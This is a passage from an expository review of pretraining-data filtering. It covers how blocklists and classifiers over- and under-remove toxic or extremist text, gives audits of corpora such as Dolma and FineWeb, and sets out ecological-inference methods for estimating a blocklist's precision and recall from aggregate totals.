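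The reply is also weakest there. The model loses almost nothing if a blocked site repeats what thousands of other sites say, but if the site has most of the available text on a rare health condition or in a minority dialect, the model could lose a large part of what it would have learned about it. Its average score on general question-answering tests would barely change. None of these experiments tested for such losses.

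The amount of text removed also depends on how precisely the filter picks out harmful text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers deleted every toxic or hateful sentence from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total. This made the model less biased and slightly worse at its tasks. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced bias less but hurt performance equally, so the performance drop came from having less text. Blocking whole sources removes far more text to get rid of the same toxic sentences. If all the toxic sentences had been in sources where only 11.3% of sentences were toxic, as on Stormfront, blocking those sources would have removed 30% of the corpus.

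The same researchers also tried having a language model rewrite toxic sentences, which lost less text than deleting them. Only 0.42% of sentences couldn't be cleaned up and had to be discarded. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxic language, which it needs to do if people use it to moderate comments. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the models trained on the data most heavily filtered by a classifier produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The model that identified it best was trained on data with the least toxic documents removed instead. This problem is separate from over-removal, because a filter that removed only harmful documents would also cause it, perhaps more severely.

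Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added 4chan posts to the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the total. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxicity as the share of 4chan posts rose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan posts to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores are weak, since guessing gives 25%. Results on eight other tests hardly changed.

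Without further treatment, the models trained on 4chan wrote more toxic text. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, the average toxicity of their output on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Weak steering lowered the score to 36 for the model trained without 4chan and to 16 for the model trained with 10%. This advantage shrank when the share of 4chan rose above 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering can reduce it without disturbing much else.

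Li and colleagues describe 4chan as "(almost) completely toxic" and use Perspective's definition of toxicity, but their posts come from the /pol/ collection, where only 37% of posts score above 0.5 on Perspective. Training data they counted as 10% toxic may therefore have been less than 4% toxic by their own definition. The other 4chan posts were argument, slang and news about elections. Since they added all the posts together, it is unclear whether the toxic posts or the others made the models better. The results are evidence against blocking the whole forum, at least for a small model that will be steered later, but they don't show whether a developer should keep its toxic posts.

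## Harmful documents in sources that are not flagged

In the running example, more than half of the harmful documents stay in the data after the developer blocks the forums. Coverage gaps like this have four main causes. Some harmful documents come from small sites that no list-maker has noticed, and others are reader comments on respectable sites. People also copy harmful text from flagged sources to unflagged ones. Finally, a list goes out of date when a site changes its address or content.

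Researchers have measured hateful comments in some detail. The evidence on the other causes is mostly individual cases, many of them found in a search for extremist text in Dolma, the open corpus used to train the Allen Institute's Olmo models.

### Extremist text in Dolma

In *Beyond the pale*, published in August 2026, Dmitry Nikolaev and Ashley Mattheis estimated how much of Dolma is extremist or hateful. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents and had four language models judge each one against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers. The models received only the text, with instructions to ignore its source.

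To check consistency, the models also classified each document by whether it met any of the three definitions. A consistent model should flag more documents for this broader question than for a single definition, but Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 for one definition and only 1,262 for any of the three. Gemma 4, the most conservative model, flagged 390 for the broader question, of which GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 on a recheck.

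Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had picked out and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Ten were extremist. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The other 14 included four news reports about extremism or terrorism and four political discussions from outside Europe and America that Mattheis couldn't classify without more context.

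So about half of the documents that passed both rounds of screening were extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate from this that the sample contains around 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the about 5 billion documents in Dolma that aren't code would include 2.5 million harmful ones. They claim only "hundreds of thousands", in case they overcounted by a factor of ten.

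They call the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out any extremist text in the documents that the models rejected, which nobody read. Reading a small random sample of the rejected documents would have told them little, since extremist documents are so rare. But the figure could also be too high, because it depends on one person's reading of 30 documents. With so few, the true share of harmful documents among those that passed the screening could easily be anywhere from 36% to 70%. For the 217 documents above, that would mean a rate between about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 1,300.

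They report that the 16 extremist and hateful documents all came from different domains, although their table lists only 15. A few of these sites were openly extremist, such as a white nationalist blog, and most of those had only one document in the sample. The others included a think tank, an Israeli news site, a satirical encyclopedia and a service that hosts email newsletters.

Together, the 15 domains supplied 24 of the 200,000 documents. Blocking them would have removed 16 harmful documents and 8 others, a precision of about two-thirds. But nobody could have known to block these domains until someone had found the harmful documents. The sample probably contains about 80 more harmful documents, and nobody has identified their domains.

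At least four of the 15 addresses belong to personal blogs on free hosting platforms. A filter based only on domains has to block all of a platform's blogs or none of them, and Penedo and colleagues had good reason to take blogging platforms off their list. A list of full addresses can block a single blog, but only after someone has found that blog.

Nikolaev and Mattheis also counted documents from KiwiFarms, a forum known for coordinated harassment, because they already knew that it was in Dolma. They found five, more than from any of the 15 domains. The sample contains roughly one in every 25,000 Dolma documents, so the whole corpus may have about 125,000 from KiwiFarms. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that some domain filtering was perhaps warranted. They don't report whether the five documents were extremist. Blocking KiwiFarms would have been easy, but even if all five were harmful, it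 would have removed only five of the roughly 100 harmful documents in the sample.

None of the 30 documents that Mattheis read was jihadist propaganda. This may be because governments list jihadist groups as terrorist organisations, so platforms remove their material more strictly. If so, the most effective filtering of this material happened before anyone crawled the web. But 30 documents are too few to establish that jihadist text is rare in Dolma.

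### Comments on respectable sites

For *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites* (2020), Zannettou, ElSherief and colleagues collected 125 million comments on 412,000 news articles from July 2016 to February 2018. They counted a comment as hateful if Perspective scored it high for severe toxicity. The last column below is the number of comments they collected from each site multiplied by the share of them counted as hateful.

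| Site | Comments collected | Hateful share | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infowars | 3.8 million | 15.3% | 581,000 |
| Politico | 0.6 million | 12.5% | 78,000 |
| The Guardian | 11.1 million | 3.9% | 433,000 |
| The New York Times | 5.0 million | 0.9% | 45,000 |

Infowars is a conspiracy site that a blocklist of unreliable sources would probably include. The Guardian, a mainstream newspaper, had a much lower rate of hateful comments, but it received so many comments overall that it had three-quarters as many hateful ones as Infowars. The Times of Israel had the same rate as Infowars, so a site's rate may depend as much on whom its articles attract as on what it publishes.

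These rates probably don't apply to all of a site's articles, because the researchers chose articles that someone had linked to on 4chan's /pol/ board or in one of six Reddit communities. Perspective also made many mistakes. On 100 comments that people had judged, 71% of the comments it flagged were hateful, and it flagged only 52% of the hateful ones. If those figures held everywhere, the true rates would be about a third higher than the reported ones. However, the human judges often disagreed with each other.

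A hateful comment matters here only if it gets into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. They then followed test comments through the steps that turn saved pages into training text. The program that extracts the main text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Olmo 3, so about 4% got through both steps. Ordinary comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%.

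Most of the removals had little to do with harm. Rules about things like length and repetition, together with URL blocklists, removed 71% of the pages with comments. The English-language filter removed 60% of the rest, and a quality filter removed about half of what remained. All these filters accept or reject whole pages, so a hateful comment under a well-written article may survive because the article is good. Respectable newspapers probably have more well-written articles than other sites.

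However, Common Crawl saves pages before any scripts run, so it misses comments that scripts load. These may include many of the comments on Politico, which used Facebook's comment system. The shares of hateful comments in the table therefore can't be used to calculate how many hateful comments end up in a training corpus.

### Copies, archives and outdated lists

One of the 15 domains in the Dolma study is an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist communities. The archive is a respectable source when judged by its publisher's purpose, but the chats are the extremists' own words, and a model trained on them may see none of the surrounding explanation. Blocking the communities' own sites would not remove these copies from the data.

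News sites copy each other as well. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019) studied word-for-word copying among mainstream and alternative outlets, and mentions many little-studied cases of sites mixing real news with fake. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) followed stories rather than exact wording. It identified a few sites, including the *Daily Mail*, that both reliable and unreliable outlets take stories from most often. But a story that spreads from one site to another isn't necessarily harmful, so these findings are weak evidence of how much harmful text gets past blocklists this way.

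Sites also change addresses. KiwiFarms appears in the Dolma study under two, one ending in .net and the other in .st, and a list with only one of them would miss pages saved from the other. Abadji and colleagues saw the opposite error in OSCAR, where harmless sites seemed to have inherited the "adult" label from previous owners of their addresses. Harmful pages also go unflagged when a disreputable publisher takes over a respectable address.

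Frequent updates only partly solve this, because corpora such as Olmo 3's combine pages from many crawls. A list that correctly labels what a site publishes now may mislabel a page saved years ago. A careful developer would need to keep old versions of the list to know when each label applied.

### GPT-2 and its list of subreddits

An early comparison seems to suggest that blocklists don't work. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in GPT-2's training data and in OpenWebText, a public imitation of that data. Both collections have about 8 million documents, found by following links posted on Reddit. OpenAI had used a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit communities), yet 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText.

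The blocklist may still have helped, since GPT-2's data might have been even more toxic without it. The two collections cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents, so they could differ in toxicity for many reasons other than the blocklist. GPT-2's data also came without web addresses, which made it harder to trace the sources of the toxic documents. A fair test would measure the toxicity of one collection of links with and without the blocklist.

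Gehman and colleagues could trace documents that were in both collections, because OpenWebText does record addresses. At least 63,000 of these had been shared on subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined (put behind a warning). About 40,000 had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Either OpenAI's list didn't include that forum or people had also posted the same links elsewhere. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald only in June 2019, months after OpenAI had announced GPT-2, so a list based on Reddit's sanctions would not yet have included it.

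A subreddit label is also less direct than a website label, because it describes the people who shared a link rather than the site that published the page. Many of the documents shared on banned subreddits were news articles.

Among news sites, published reliability ratings had a Spearman correlation of −0.35 with the share of each site's documents that were toxic. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Less reliable sites therefore tended to have a larger share of toxic documents, but there were many exceptions. A developer who blocked unreliable news sites would remove some toxic text but leave a lot of it on sites with good ratings, especially since unreliable sites supplied fewer documents.

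### Harmful text and text about harm

The size of the coverage gap depends on whether an audit separates harmful pages from pages that discuss harm. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used a language model to make this distinction for 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They called a page "toxic" if it promoted or enabled harm and "topical" if it only reported on harm or explained it. An encyclopedia article about riots and a guide to recovering from an eating disorder are both topical.

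| Collection | Toxic pages | Toxic sexual pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

In FineWeb, pages about harm are nearly three times as common as harmful pages. An audit that counted both as harmful would make the gap left by source labels look almost four times as large as it is, and removing all the pages it counted would delete much of what a model could learn about history, medicine and crime.

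Some of their examples of toxic pages come from ordinary websites. For instance, they list under self-harm a page that explains how to vomit quietly, from a soundproofing website that nobody would put on a blocklist.

FineWeb's developers block adult sites by address, and sexual pages are less than half as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. But other kinds of toxic page make up about 2% of Common Crawl and at least 3% of FineWeb, as one would expect if the blocklist removed little besides pornography. FineWeb's quality filters may explain some of the increase, since they discard many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything that remains.

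The totals are less certain than the size of the audit suggests. Mendu and colleagues tested their labelling method on 491 pages that experts had judged. The method found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labelled toxic really were. However, they had deliberately filled this test set with harmful and borderline pages, whereas about 90% of pages on the open web are neither harmful nor about harm. If the method wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless pages, false alarms would make up nearly half of C4's toxic total.

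The web audit's figures for hate and violence, 0.2% to 0.3%, are four to six times the Dolma estimate of 1 in 2,000 (0.05%). The two studies used different definitions and corpora, and only the Dolma estimate was corrected for false alarms, based on the expert's reading.

### True articles that people use to mislead

Some researchers argue that source labels miss an even larger problem, because people use accurate reporting from reliable outlets to support false claims. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) studied news links that American voters posted on Twitter between 2018 and 2021. They identified mainstream articles that people who shared fake news also tended to share, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets. They then used a program to search both groups for "potentially misleading narratives", simple claims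 such as "vaccines harm people" that recur in fake news or that fact-checkers have rejected.

The articles shared alongside fake news contained an average of 0.94 such narratives each, compared with 0.58 in the other group. Goel and colleagues treat the 0.58 as background noise, since any two news articles on a topic will have some phrases in common. After they adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, the odds of containing at least one such narrative were about 1.24 times as high for articles shared alongside fake news as for the other group.

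For training data, this is weak evidence of a coverage gap. One example is a *Washington Post* article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, because most people had been vaccinated by then, but opponents of vaccination could use it to suggest that vaccines don't work. The harm came from how people used the headline, and a training corpus that includes the article doesn't necessarily include the tweets that misused it. Of nine articles examined with narratives about vaccinated people spreading disease, three had misleading headlines, two were old stories revived in a new context, and four had no obvious misleading use. Most of these documents would probably be labelled harmless whether the label came from reading them or from their source.

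### How much a few missed documents matter

How serious a coverage gap is depends on whether the damage comes from the share of harmful documents in the data or from their number. In the running example, blocking the forums lowers the share of harmful documents from 0.28% to 0.17%. If the corpus were ten times as large, with the same proportions, the remaining share would still be 0.17%, but the number of harmful documents left would rise from 16,380 to 163,800.

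A model's tendency to produce toxic language seems to depend mostly on the share of its training documents that are toxic. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 further training on either non-toxic or toxic documents, then had it write 25 short passages without a prompt. The original model had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic passage. The chance was 9% after training on non-toxic documents and 93% after training on toxic ones. A blocklist that misses half of the toxic documents is therefore still useful, because it lowers their share of the training data.

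Large models also tolerate other kinds of bad data well. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that they even benefited from training on documents with the words in random order. But a model can't learn a dangerous procedure from scrambled words, so this result is reassuring only about low-quality text.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to keep out of a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to stop it from learning Spanish. Filtering out the Spanish stories worked when the filter caught all of them, but its effect dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few. They also cite evidence that a small amount of maliciously written text can influence a model even when the dataset is very large.

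Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did a similar test with medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to remove medical text, then changed some of its labels at random. When the classifier was fairly accurate to begin with, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Some of those errors made the filter remove harmless passages, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of missing harmful ones.

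These experiments don't show whether the number of missed documents or their share of the corpus matters more. In the Spanish test the corpus stayed the same size, so the number of missed stories and their share rose together. Rathi and Radford trained models of different sizes and gave the larger ones more text. The number of medical passages the filter missed must have grown too, yet filtering became more effective compared with no filtering. Removing whole documents left their largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. This suggests that a model needs more than a fixed number of missed documents to learn a whole field such as medicine. However, the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn from the few samples a filter misses.

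*DETER* (2026) describes a method that trains the model against harmful text as well as filtering it out. This method also relies on a classifier, so it doesn't correct for harmful documents that the classifier misses. Those documents stay in the ordinary training data, and the model learns from them as usual.

The more direct remedy is to filter more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work if they set it to remove nearly everything related to medicine, but the models then did somewhat worse on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that found 98% of the documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data.

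## What group totals can reveal about documents: ecological inference

An auditor may know how many documents a blocklist removes and how many documents in the corpus are harmful, but not how many of the removed documents are harmful. For example, a developer might report only that its blocklist matched 1% of a crawl, and outside researchers who scanned the same crawl might report only that 0.284% of it is harmful. These are the totals in the running example when the developer blocks the forums. Neither report gives the number of documents that are both flagged and harmful, which is needed to calculate precision and recall.

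Political scientists have the same problem with elections. Officials publish the number of votes for each candidate in each precinct, and the census counts the Black and white residents, but the ballot is secret, so nobody knows how each group voted. *Ecological inference* means drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals like these. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relation between group averages also holds for individuals.

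### Correlations across groups and across individuals

Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* gave the classic warning against inferring individual correlations from group ones, using the 1930 American census. Across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of people who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946, close to the maximum of 1. Across the 97 million individuals aged ten or over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so the great majority of both groups could read.

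The two correlations can even have opposite signs. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (10% against 3%), and the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was 0.118 across individuals. Across divisions it was −0.619, because divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Presumably immigrants tended to settle in regions where most other people could read.

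The running example has a similar gap. The correlation between a source's flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not) and its harm rate is 0.98, weighting each source by its number of documents. Across the 10 million documents, the correlation between flag and harm is 0.22. Of the flagged documents, 88% are harmless, and 58% of the harmful documents are unflagged, so treating the 0.98 as a fact about documents would greatly overstate how well the flag identifies harmful ones.

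Robinson gives a formula that links the two correlations. It becomes very simple for a blocklist, because all documents from a source have the same flag:

correlation across documents = correlation across sources × √(between-source share)

The between-source share in the example is about 5%. Its square root is 0.225, and multiplying 0.98 by 0.225 gives 0.22. A blocklist's correlation with harm in documents can't be higher than 0.225 on this corpus, however well the blocklist matches the harm rates of sources.

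The correlation across sources also depends on how finely one divides them. The 0.98 assumes that every forum has a harm rate of 12%. Splitting the forums into equal halves with rates of 22% and 2%, as before, would lower the correlation across sources to 0.75 and leave the correlation across documents at 0.22. Similarly, in the census data, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across the 48 states but 0.946 across the nine larger divisions. So a high correlation across sources may partly result from combining different sources into larger groups. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.35 between the reliability of news sites and their share of toxic documents. This is also a correlation across sources, so it doesn't measure how well a site's rating predicts the toxicity of a single article.

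### Bounds that need no assumptions

Totals do rule out some possibilities. In 1953, the sociologists Duncan and Davis showed how to work out which ones, using an example that Cho and Manski (2008) reproduce in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*. In 1940, Chicago had 409,853 employed women, of whom 33,674 were domestic servants and 27,601 were not white. Even if every employed nonwhite woman had been a servant, the other 6,073 servants must have been white. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women were therefore servants, but the same totals allow anything from 0% to 100% for employed nonwhite women.

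For a corpus, let X be the share of documents that are flagged and T the share that are harmful. Let b_f be the harm rate among flagged documents and b_u the harm rate among unflagged ones. Then:

T = X × b_f + (1 − X) × b_u

This always holds, because every harmful document is either flagged or unflagged. The auditor knows X and T, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Since b_u must be between 0 and 1, the equation limits b_f:

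- b_f is at least (T − (1 − X)) ÷ X, or 0 if that is negative.
- b_f is at most T ÷ X, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

The blocklist's precision is the harm rate among flagged documents, b_f, and its recall is X × b_f ÷ T, where X is the share of documents flagged and T is the overall harm rate. With X = 1% and T = 0.284%, precision can be anywhere from 0% to 28.4% and recall anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the flagged forums could contain none of the 28,380 harmful documents or all of them.

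These bounds guarantee some over-removal, although they don't constrain recall. Only 28,380 documents in the corpus are harmful, so at least 71,620 of the 100,000 that the developer removed must be harmless. An auditor can establish this without reading any documents. The bounds on the harm rate among unflagged documents are also narrow, from 0% to 0.287%, because nearly all documents are unflagged.

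The table shows how the bounds change with the two totals.

| Case | Flagged share X | Harmful share T | Possible precision | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1% | 0.284% | 0% to 28.4% | 0% to 100% |
| Shorter blocklist | 0.1% | 0.284% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 35% |
| Longer blocklist | 10% | 0.284% | 0% to 2.8% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of a corpus that is almost all flagged | 99% | 12% | 11.1% to 12.1% | 92% to 100% |

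Whichever documents a blocklist flags, its recall must be low if it flags far fewer documents than there are harmful ones, and its precision must be low if it flags far more. The bounds on recall and precision are both narrow only in the last row, where there are fewer unflagged documents than harmful ones, so most of the harmful ones have to be flagged.

Published figures can be used to roughly estimate the limit on recall. The blocklist that Penedo and colleagues tested matched 0.73% of pages, and Mendu and colleagues classified 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic. If both figures held for the same crawl, the blocklist could catch at most 18% of the toxic pages, even if every page it matched was toxic. For toxic sexual pages, which were 2.2% of the crawl, the limit would be 33%. But the two studies used different samples, and false alarms may have inflated the toxic shares, which would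 make the true limits higher.

An auditor can sometimes narrow the bounds by getting separate totals for parts of the corpus, such as languages, topics or crawl dates. Suppose one part contains all 100,000 forum documents and 1,000 others, and 12,005 of its documents are harmful. At least 11,005 of those must be forum documents, so precision is between 11.0% and 12.0%, and recall for the whole corpus is between 39% and 42%. Uncertainty remains only when a total combines flagged and unflagged sources. With a separate harm total for every source, the auditor could calculate precision and recall exactly, because each source is either entirely flagged or entirely unflagged.

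### Goodman's regression

To get a single estimate instead of a range, the auditor has to add an assumption. The simplest method, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, compares parts of the corpus with different flagged shares. Write X_j and T_j for the flagged and harmful shares of part j. If b_f and b_u are the same in every part, the earlier equation becomes a straight line:

T_j = b_u + (b_f − b_u) × X_j

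The auditor plots T_j against X_j and fits a line. The line's height at X_j = 0 estimates b_u, the harm rate in a part with no flagged documents, and its height at X_j = 1 estimates b_f, the harm rate in a part with only flagged documents.

Cho and Manski work through an example with two precincts. In one, 30% of voters are Black and 60% of all voters chose the Democrat. In the other, 44.9% are Black and 51.3% of all voters chose the Democrat. If each group votes the same way in both precincts, 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters must have chosen the Democrat. If instead Black and white voters within each precinct vote alike, 60% of Black voters chose the Democrat in the first precinct and 51.3% in the second. Both answers fit the totals exactly, so choosing between them depends entirely on which assumption one accepts.

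The regression can still work if the rates vary from part to part, as long as the variation is unrelated to the flagged share. Goodman warned that this condition would hold only in special circumstances.

Ecological inference can fail. For example, suppose a corpus has three parts, and the auditor can see only each part's flagged share and total harm rate.

| Flagged share | Harm rate, flagged documents | Harm rate, unflagged documents | Total harm rate |
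|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.10% | 0.160% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.165% | 0.283% |
| 2% | 12% | 0.30% | 0.534% |

The regression gives a harm rate of about 25% for flagged documents, more than twice the true rate. For the part with a flagged share of 1%, this implies a recall of 88%, when the true recall is 42%. An auditor who relied on this estimate would report that the blocklist had removed most of the harmful documents, although more than half remained.

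The error comes from the unflagged documents, whose harm rate rises by about 0.13 percentage points for every extra percentage point of flagged documents. In the totals, this looks the same as an extra 13% of the flagged documents being harmful, which raises 12% to 25%. This could easily happen on the web. For instance, a part of the corpus about politics might have both more notorious forums and more vicious comments on ordinary sites than a part about gardening.

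A line can fit the group totals closely and still give the wrong rates. This one passes within 0.001 percentage points of all three totals. But if 25% of flagged documents and 0.034% of unflagged ones really were harmful in every part of a corpus, its totals would be almost identical to these, so no test on the totals could reliably distinguish that corpus from this one.

The same thing happened in the 1968 American presidential election, an example used in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026). George Wallace ran as a segregationist, and a survey found that only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for him. Yet in North Carolina he did best in counties with larger Black populations, where White voters were more likely to support him. A naive regression would wrongly suggest that Black voters preferred him.

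The error can also go the other way if the people who maintain a blocklist know some languages better than others. Suppose 0.5% of the documents in each of three languages are harmful, and the blocklist flags 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the documents in those languages. Suppose also that every flagged document is harmful. Since the harm rate is the same in every language, the regression line is flat. The regression therefore estimates a harm rate of 0.5% for flagged documents, the same as for unflagged ones, when the true rate for flagged documents is 100%.

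Even when the assumption holds, small errors can distort the regression's estimate for blocklists because flagged documents are so rare. In the three-part corpus, the auditor must extend the line from a flagged share of 2% to one of 100%. If a classifier's false alarms raised the total for the last part by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate for flagged documents would rise by about 7 points, from 25% to 32%. A single unusual part can also cause a large error. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which about half of a minority group supported a candidate, and the regression's estimate was almost exactly right. They then added one precinct where nearly everyone belonged to the group and all of the group's members supported the candidate. The group's true rate of support rose only to 53%, but the new estimate was more than 40 points too high.

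### King's method and its critics

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a book that combined the bounds with Goodman's regression. McCue (1999), in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method*, summarises the procedure. For a corpus, it would work like this:

1. Work out which pairs of b_f and b_u are possible in each part. They form a straight line, and the Duncan–Davis bounds are its ends. In the part with a flagged share of 1%, the line runs from b_f = 0% and b_u = 0.286% to b_f = 28.3% and b_u = 0%.
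2. Assume that the true pairs for all the parts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate is below 0% or above 100%. Five numbers describe it: two for its centre, two for its spread and one for how the two rates vary together.
3. Find the five numbers that make the observed totals most likely.
4. For each part, take the slice of the distribution that lies along the part's line. The average of that slice is the estimate for the part.
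5. Combine the parts, weighting each by its number of flagged documents.

The method gives an estimate for each part and for the whole corpus, and no estimate can fall outside the bounds. Goodman's regression doesn't enforce the bounds. In part of a Wisconsin congressional district, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that it put the share of Donald Trump's voters who also voted for the Republican congressman at 102%.

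King's method lets the rates vary between parts, but it still assumes that their average doesn't depend on X_j. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that Goodman's regression needs the same assumption, so King's method doesn't remove the cause of the error in the three-part corpus. The bounds wouldn't reveal the error either, because the wrong answer of 25% is below all three upper limits for flagged documents (31.9%, 28.3% and 26.7%).

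Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998) reviewed King's book harshly in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*. They tested his method on data for which they knew the truth. Its estimates were far off and no better than those from Goodman's regression, and its built-in checks didn't reliably detect the errors. The most accurate method was the "neighbourhood model", which assumes that every group in a precinct supports a candidate at the same rate. If 100 of a precinct's 500 voters are Hispanic and a candidate gets 90 votes, this model assigns 18 of them to Hispanic voters.

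The neighbourhood model would be a strange choice for a blocklist, because it assumes that flagged and unflagged documents in the same part have the same harm rate. In the running example, it would put precision at 0.284%. Its success against King's method is not a reason to use it, but shows how much a method's accuracy depends on whether its assumption suits the data.

King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), accusing the reviewers of misunderstanding the method and their own results, and of refusing to share their data and software. According to McCue, the reviewers answered that King had been the first to refuse. The two sides also disagreed about whether the reviewers had used the built-in checks properly. In *Rejoinder to King* (1999), Freedman and colleagues accept that the method works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that when the assumptions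 fail, the estimates and the stated margins of error are both unreliable, and the checks don't distinguish the method's failures from its successes.

King later made a more modest case for the method in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*. He describes it as more robust than Goodman's regression, but how much more depends on the data. Sometimes the bounds add a great deal of information and sometimes very little. That is a fair defence, but it is of little help to an auditor of a blocklist, because the bounds on precision are usually wide when flagged documents are rare.

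McCue adds a statistical criticism, which is that the method may improve the estimates for single precincts but is unlikely to improve the overall figure. Cho and Manski cite simulations in which King's method and ordinary regression nearly always gave the same answer. (McCue also argues that King miscalculated the slice in step 4. This seems to be wrong. Cutting off the edges of a bell-shaped distribution doesn't change the relative heights of what is left, and Kuriwaki and McCartan give the same result as King.)

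Recent tests support the critics on the main point. Kuriwaki and McCartan used North Carolina's public register of 5.1 million voters, which records each person's race and party. They calculated totals for each of 2,465 precincts, used several methods to estimate party registration by race from those totals, and checked the estimates against the register. In the register, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. All the methods overestimated the gap, partly because Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere.

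The state's Hispanic voters are more like flagged documents, since they made up only 5% of the register and at most 27% of any precinct. Goodman's regression underestimated the Democratic share among them, and King's method overestimated it by more. An auditor who ran both methods would at least have noticed that the estimates disagreed. But agreement between the estimates would be only weak evidence that they were accurate, because both methods depend on the same assumption.

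### Narrowing the bounds with weaker assumptions

Economists who study *partial identification* start with the full range of answers consistent with the data, then add assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows that range. Cross and Manski (2000), in *Regressions, Short and Long*, apply this approach to problems in which one dataset links groups to outcomes and another links the same groups to personal characteristics. When filtering training data, one dataset would contain the harm total for each part of a corpus, and the other would contain the number of flagged documents in each part.

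Duncan and Davis's approach also works for outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose an auditor has the harm scores of all documents, from 0 to 1, and knows that 1% of the documents are flagged, but not which ones. The average score of the flagged documents must lie between the average of the lowest-scoring 1% and the average of the highest-scoring 1%. If every score is either 0 or 1, these limits are the Duncan–Davis bounds.

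The table shows what a few assumptions would achieve in the running example, starting from the bounds.

| Assumption | Possible precision | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 28.4% | 0% to 100% |
| Flagged documents are harmful at least as often as unflagged ones | 0.28% to 28.4% | 1% to 100% |
| Flagged documents are harmful at least ten times as often | 2.6% to 28.4% | 9% to 100% |
| Between 0.1% and 0.2% of unflagged documents are harmful | 8.6% to 18.5% | 30% to 65% |

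Assuming only that the blocklist is better than a random one helps very little. Limits on the harm rate of unflagged documents help much more, because unflagged documents outnumber flagged ones 99 to 1. But the auditor needs some basis for those limits, such as a sample of unflagged documents that someone has read.

One can also keep only half of Goodman's assumption, that flagged documents have the same harm rate in every part of the corpus, and assume nothing about the unflagged ones. This half is true in the three-part corpus, so the shared rate must be within the bounds for all three parts, which makes it at most 26.7%. That limit is slightly tighter than the 28.3% from the middle part alone and, unlike the regression's 25%, it is correct.

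Cho and Manski point out that if no rate fits all the parts under an assumption, that assumption must be false. The three totals are strictly inconsistent with both rates being constant, because the line between the first two parts has a slope of 0.248 and the line between the last two has a slope of 0.251. But an auditor whose totals came from an imperfect classifier would attribute such a small difference to measurement error.

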